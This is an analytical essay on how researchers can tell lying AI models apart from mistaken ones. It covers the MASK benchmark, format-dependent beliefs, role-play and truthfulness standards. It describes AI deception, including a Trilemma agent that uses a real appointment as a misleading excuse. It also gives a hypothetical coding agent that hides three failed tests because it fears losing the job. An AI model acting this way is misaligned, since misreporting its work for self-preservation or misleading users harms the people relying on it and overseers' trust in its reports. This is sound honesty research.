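*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test that tries to separate lying from being wrong. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns something the researchers can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a task writing publicity for someone. The researchers then ask the model about the same matter three times neutrally, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They use another language model to classify the answer that each reply commits to.

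MASK counts a model's statement under pressure as a lie if it differs from the model's neutral answer. If the neutral answers conflict, or the model doesn't know, MASK records "no belief" and doesn't count anything the model says under pressure as a lie. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which a false reply could plausibly deceive someone, rather than checking whether the model intended to mislead. To check the results, they asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its replies under pressure had been truthful, and its answers matched their verdicts 83.6% of the time.

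The leading models of early 2025, all since superseded, lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of examples. The "no belief" rule makes these rates hard to compare. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B lied least of any model, in 13.1% of examples, but was honest in only 13.9%. In the rest, it was evasive or had no consistent belief. When it had a belief and did not evade the question, it contradicted that belief about half the time, compared with about 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

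Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which gave them more beliefs to contradict. Models trained with more computing power also had worse honesty scores. That trend weakened when the researchers left out examples where the model had no belief, and it disappeared on a stricter score that also gave each model ten chances to lie.

### One statement, two verdicts

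The "no belief" rule is a sensible way to treat unstable answers, and most interpretationists would approve of it. But it only detects conflicts among answers to the questions researchers ask. A model could give the same answer to all five neutral questions and still contradict it in a format nobody tried.

Suppose a tour company in Michigan uses the invented Baikal model to answer visitors' questions, and tells it to show the Great Lakes at their best. When a visitor asks about Baikal, the model replies that the Great Lakes hold more water. A Siberian company gives the same model the opposite instructions, and it replies that Baikal holds more. The researcher compares both replies with the model's belief, which she can elicit in several ways.

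| How the researcher elicits the belief | Belief she records | Reply in Michigan | Reply in Siberia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open question | Baikal holds more | Lie | Honest |
| True/false item | The Great Lakes hold more | Honest mistake | Lie |
| Both, and they must agree | None | Not a lie | Not a lie |

She can't tell from the stated probability of 70% whether either reply is a lie until she decides how improbable the model must find a claim to count as believing it false. The model gives the Great Lakes a 30% chance, so the Michigan reply is a lie if anything under 50% is low enough, but neither reply is a lie if the limit is 20%.

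An overall rate of lying can hide this problem. Suppose the researcher pressures the model about 100 pairs of lakes, and it always takes a side. Its open and true/false answers agree on 80 pairs, and its pressured statements contradict both answers on 18 of these. On the other 20 pairs, each statement must contradict one answer and match the other. Suppose 12 contradict the open answer and 8 contradict the true/false answer. She will count 30 lies if she elicits beliefs with open questions and 26 if she uses true/false items. The totals are close, but the two methods label 20 of the 100 statements differently, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to train a lie detector on those labels.

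### When the goals are unknown too

Whether a statement is deceptive also depends on the model's goals, which are seldom clear. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers therefore lack examples they can confidently label as deception. In one case, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will let him build a biological weapon, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan.

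A test that compares answers with beliefs would classify the letter as a lie, but a liar wouldn't normally announce the lie. Perhaps the model wanted both to refuse and to obey the instruction about the letter. Or perhaps it wanted to deceive the user and couldn't suppress its habit of adding explanations. Both interpretations attribute the same belief about viruses to the model, but different intentions.

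Deceptive behaviour can also be a reflex. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, while a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. They could test this by changing what Alice already knows, or making her openly sceptical, and seeing whether the model adjusts its answers.

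Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. If it understood the request as a writing exercise, it wasn't trying to fool anyone.

A prompt may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, even though the same model calls itself Gemini in other conversations. The usual method of labelling lies again relies on the realist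 assumption that a belief elicited in one conversation persists in another.

Some researchers respond by leaving intention out of the definition of deception. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a definition from the study of animal behaviour, in which deception is a misrepresentation that can influence what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. This definition is easier to apply, but it also counts a stick insect's resemblance to a twig as deception. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) supplies the intention by giving the model a reason to lie or telling it to, and measures how often it then fails to give a correct answer it can otherwise produce. This separates lying from ignorance, but a model told to lie may only be following instructions.

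In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", statements a model makes while believing them to be false, whatever its purpose. They accept any one of three things as enough to show that a model believes a claim. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the claim, such as the output of a program the model has just run. The model may assert the claim once the researchers remove some pressure to deny it and change as little else as possible. Or the model may have had to learn the claim to do well in training.

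These grounds can conflict. Suppose a conversation includes an encyclopedia page that swaps the volumes of Baikal and the Great Lakes, but the model learned the right figures in training. By this definition, it believes both that the Great Lakes hold more and that Baikal does, so either answer is a knowing falsehood. Removing pressure also doesn't resolve ordinary disagreement between answers to differently formatted questions, since an open question and a true/false item are equally neutral. The evidence in the conversation is the most useful of the three grounds because anyone can check it in the transcript.

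### Lies on every interpretation

Someone who accepts indeterminacy can still say that a model determinately lies when it lies on every admissible interpretation of its behaviour. In practice, a researcher would elicit the model's belief in as many formats as possible and count a lie only where every format yields the same belief. MASK's rule is a modest version of this policy.

This rule can give a definite verdict on two statements together even when it can't give one on either alone. The Baikal model lied in Michigan if it believes that Baikal holds more, and in Siberia if it believes the opposite. So if every admissible interpretation gives it one of these beliefs and an intention to mislead whenever it contradicts that belief, it definitely lied to one of the two visitors, although there is no fact about which one.

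The rule's weakness is that it excuses incoherent models. *Truthful AI* warns that a developer who wanted a system that could lie without being classed as dishonest might build one to which the concept of belief hardly applies. A defender can reply that not lying is a low standard. If a model has no belief either way on the best interpretation, its unqualified assertions aren't lies, but they break the stronger rule against asserting what one doesn't believe.

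### Whose lie?

The verdict about the two tour companies assumes that the same believer gave both replies. If each conversation has its own believer, two different speakers gave them, and perhaps neither lied. MASK also compares different instances. It puts its neutral questions to a "helpful assistant" in a fresh conversation, while the pressure prompt often gives the model a role to play.

A researcher who wants to know whether a particular instance lied could question it in the same conversation. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a model keeping up a lie may also lie in its answers. The researcher then has to rely on the model's behavior in other conversations, which means asking other instances. Their answers are still good evidence if the conversations differ only in the pressure to lie, because all the instances begin with the same dispositions.

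Treating lies as relative to a persona handles the case of the secret service agent well. The character lies to the President, while the Assistant, which is writing the scene, needn't be lying to the user. But this approach could be used to excuse any falsehood, since we can always invent a character who sincerely believes what the model just said. It shouldn't excuse a model whose user hasn't agreed to any fiction and acts on the reply. Shanahan and colleagues similarly note that someone tricked into sending real money would find little consolation in learning that the agent was only playing a part.

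Shanahan and colleagues also offer a way to tell different kinds of falsehood apart without attributing beliefs to a base model. A model may be making something up, playing a truthful character who is misinformed, or playing a character who deceives. Regenerating the answer exposes invention but doesn't distinguish deception from sincere error, since both may produce consistent answers. However, a deceiver's answers should change with what the listener knows.

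In their example, a model plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To cheat them both, the dealer has to mislead the first about the age and the second about the mileage. A researcher can expose the dealer by playing each buyer in turn and comparing the answers.

A careless version of this test would wrongly classify the Baikal model as lying, because its answers differ between formats, though they are steady within each one. The researcher should therefore keep the format fixed and change only what the user knows. If the model keeps giving the same answer, she has no evidence that it is tailoring falsehoods to its listener. The test would still miss a model that tells everyone the same lie, which is often a good strategy when no listener knows the truth.

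### What an assertion commits a speaker to

G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though it may well be true. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts something presents herself as believing it or having grounds for it. We might therefore understand honesty as keeping the commitments that come with an assertion. The speaker should be able to give her grounds, and she should accept the assertion's obvious consequences, rely on it later, and say so if she changes her mind.

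Researchers can check whether a model stands by what it says without finding a hidden belief. If the Baikal model writes that Baikal holds more, and two messages later marks that statement as false without comment, it has gone back on what it said, whatever it believed at the time. It is less clear that a reply in one conversation commits the model to anything in a new one. A company could settle this by taking responsibility for everything its model says, as it does for its staff.

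Philosophers disagree about whether the main rule for assertion is to say only what you believe (a belief norm) or only what your evidence supports (a justification norm). Suppose Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. She may say that it is safe under a justification norm, but not under a belief norm. A justification norm is easier to apply to models whose evidence is in the conversation, because we can compare what they say with that evidence even if their beliefs are indeterminate.

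Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models understand Moore's paradox. The models generally judged Moore's sentence to be worse than an ordinary one and better than an outright contradiction, as people do. They also distinguished asserting from reciting. When a speaker read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and added that she didn't believe it, the acceptance rate was 40 percentage points higher than when she was asserting it, or 53 points higher when the models reasoned first.

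However, the models didn't seem to reach these judgments by reasoning about the speaker. Zheng and colleagues asked them separately what Robin would say in various situations and which situations might explain what she said. Most models indicated that someone in the skywalk case would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe it", yet they listed the skywalk case as a possible explanation when given that sentence. In their written reasoning, the models often cited a rule about the paradox, so they may have been applying a fact they had learned about such sentences. Judging Robin correctly also doesn't show that a model will keep its own commitments.

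A determined liar can also keep most of these commitments by defending his story, accepting what follows from it and never retracting it. Defenders of the approach can reply that he still has to give grounds for the story, and will have to invent them. This requirement helps expose the lie if someone can check the grounds, as they often can when a model cites a document or a test result.

One could go further and require a model to give the same answer in every query format, which the cross-format ratio from Liu and colleagues measures. Consistency makes a model easier to rely on and to hold to what it says. But a model that repeats the same falsehood in every format scores perfectly, whether it is mistaken or lying, while the Baikal model scores badly without any sign of wanting to mislead. Consistency measured this way is therefore more a precondition for clear lies and clear honesty than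 a form of honesty.

### Truthfulness instead of honesty

*Truthful AI* proposes judging AI systems mostly by whether their statements are true, rather than by what they believe. It mainly targets negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators would consider what information the system had and what current systems can understand, but not why it made the statement. They could apply this standard to the Baikal model immediately. Any recent system should be able to get the two volumes right or say that it is unsure, so "False" is a negligent falsehood and the open answer is acceptable.

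The category of negligent falsehood doesn't distinguish error from deceit. Suppose two shopping assistants tell customers that a laptop's battery lasts 12 hours, when it lasts eight. One relied on a misprint in the manual and overlooked the correct figure in a test report. The other read the correct figure and hid it to make the sale. Both statements are negligent falsehoods, because both assistants had the right information. But if the shop corrects the manual, only the first assistant will improve. The second will probably mislead customers about the warranty too, and its falsehoods will keep favouring the shop, while honest mistakes should sometimes work against the shop.

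Defenders can answer that the customer ends up with the wrong laptop in both cases. *Truthful AI* also argues that an honesty standard would have gaps. A developer who rewards a system both for honesty and for convenient falsehoods may end up with one that believes the falsehoods. And in a network of AI systems, the one that talks to the customer might sincerely repeat another's deliberate falsehood, like a company spokesperson whose colleagues have misled her. The paper still supports using tests of honesty where they work, as one part of a truthfulness standard.

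It can also recover some of the lost distinction by redefining a lie without mentioning belief. A lie becomes a falsehood that the system has strongly optimised for its own benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. One could test the shopping assistants for this by varying both the battery life in the test report and the reward for a sale. If an assistant says "12 hours" whenever a sale is rewarded and gives the correct figure whenever it isn't, its statements depend on the reward rather than the facts. This is a good test, but it requires some idea of what benefits the system, and it can't distinguish a plan to deceive from a habit learned in training.

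A standard that prohibits only falsehoods permits misleading people with the truth. In an experiment in *Trilemma* (2026), an AI agent acts for Alice, who wants to avoid working with Bob. The agent accepts a four o'clock appointment offered by a third person, then gives it as the reason Alice can't take the task she wants to avoid. When Alice has no such preference, the agent asks to move the appointment and takes the task. The appointment is real, so the excuse contains no falsehood. Most of the deception in the study used true facts in a similar way.

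*Truthful AI* suggests dealing with misleading behavior by asking the system follow-up questions, such as whether independent auditors would judge that it had been misleading in the past few minutes. If they would, a truthful system has to say so. The method works only if someone thinks to ask and the system is truthful about its own conduct.

### The charge of bullshit

Many critics say that models neither lie nor make honest mistakes, because they don't care about the truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of speech bullshit. Wyatt's *Output first* explains that the best-known version of the charge separates two kinds. Soft bullshit only requires indifference to whether one's words are true, while hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is up to. On this version, models produce at least soft bullshit, whatever we decide about their intentions.

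The charge seems to fit format disagreement rather well. If a model's answer depends on the wording of the query and not on the volumes of the lakes, the model is in one sense indifferent to the facts. But this needs to be tested topic by topic. Wyatt reports two objections by Gunkel and Coghlan along these lines. Models that developers have trained to be correct do seem to track the truth, so they aren't wholly indifferent to it. The charge also applies equally to everything a model writes, so it doesn't distinguish a list of five articles that don't exist from a referee report that finds real flaws in a paper. Defenders of the charge could say that a model is indifferent about some subjects and not others, but they would then need evidence about how its answers respond to the facts, much as an interpretationist does.

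Wyatt proposes judging the output instead. He argues that an assertion offered as a contribution to some inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. This test counts only some outputs as bullshit and doesn't require a theory of the model's mind. A statement with some connection to the truth can also fail it, such as a waiter's description of sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas". Like the truthfulness standard, though, the test doesn't distinguish a deceiver from someone who was careful but mistaken, because both may give answers that are no use to the person asking.

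### Lies that are hard to deny

Some falsehoods would be lies on almost any view. Suppose a programming agent runs 40 tests and sees that three fail. It writes in its private reasoning that the user will take the job away if he finds out, so it will tell him that all the tests passed. It deletes the three lines about the failures from its report, tells him that all 40 passed, and keeps trying to fix the same three faults.

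The agent's false report depends on the true information. If the agent really believed that all the tests had passed, it wouldn't know which lines to delete. To predict the details of what it hides, we have to suppose that it believes the three tests failed even while it is writing the report. This counts against the view that the agent has an access table with conflicting rows, one for repairing code and one for reporting to users, and sincerely believes what it says in each condition. By contrast, nothing suggests that the Baikal model uses the claim that Baikal holds more in order to answer "False".

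The case meets the remaining conditions too. The evidence is in the conversation, so the belief doesn't depend on what the model remembers or on how a researcher elicits it. The same instance, with the same persona, reads the results and reports them. The user hasn't asked for a story, and the agent has stated what it intends him to believe. An interpretationist, a dispositionalist who sets consciousness aside, a fragmentationist and a representationalist who finds suitable internal states could all call this a lie. Chalmers could call it at least a quasi-lie, since it involves a quasi-belief and a quasi-desire. Only someone who denies that models can assert, believe or intend anything would have to deny that the model lied, and even a fictionalist can say that the character the user is talking to has lied.

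Few real cases will be this clear. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect why it acts, and it may not mention any plan to deceive. Even reasoning that mentions deception can be ambiguous. The agents in *Trilemma* sometimes noticed that a reply would be deceptive and then argued themselves out of the worry. An agent that has convinced itself that its excuse is fair is harder to classify than one that has decided to lie, as with self-deception in people. But we can still call the clear cases lies, as long as we don't assume that every falsehood is either a lie or an honest mistake.

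### The Baikal model

If the two interpretations of the Baikal model are tied, neither of its replies to the tour companies' visitors is determinately a lie or determinately honest. By the truthfulness standard, the reply in Michigan is a negligent falsehood and the reply in Siberia is acceptable, however little the facts influenced either reply.

The researcher could create a clearer case by putting a reference table into the conversation. Suppose the model reads the correct volumes from it and works out for the tour company that Baikal holds 900 cubic kilometres more. The company then offers a bonus for every booking, and the model tells the next visitor that the Great Lakes hold more and leaves Baikal out of the chart it draws. The model is now contradicting a definite belief, whatever its answers were before it saw the table. If changing the bonus also changes what it tells visitors,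 that is good evidence that it means to mislead them.

The model could also lie about Baikal without any table. It believes that Baikal is a lake in every format and on every sensible interpretation, so it would be lying if it told a visitor that Baikal was a mountain range in order to keep him in Michigan.
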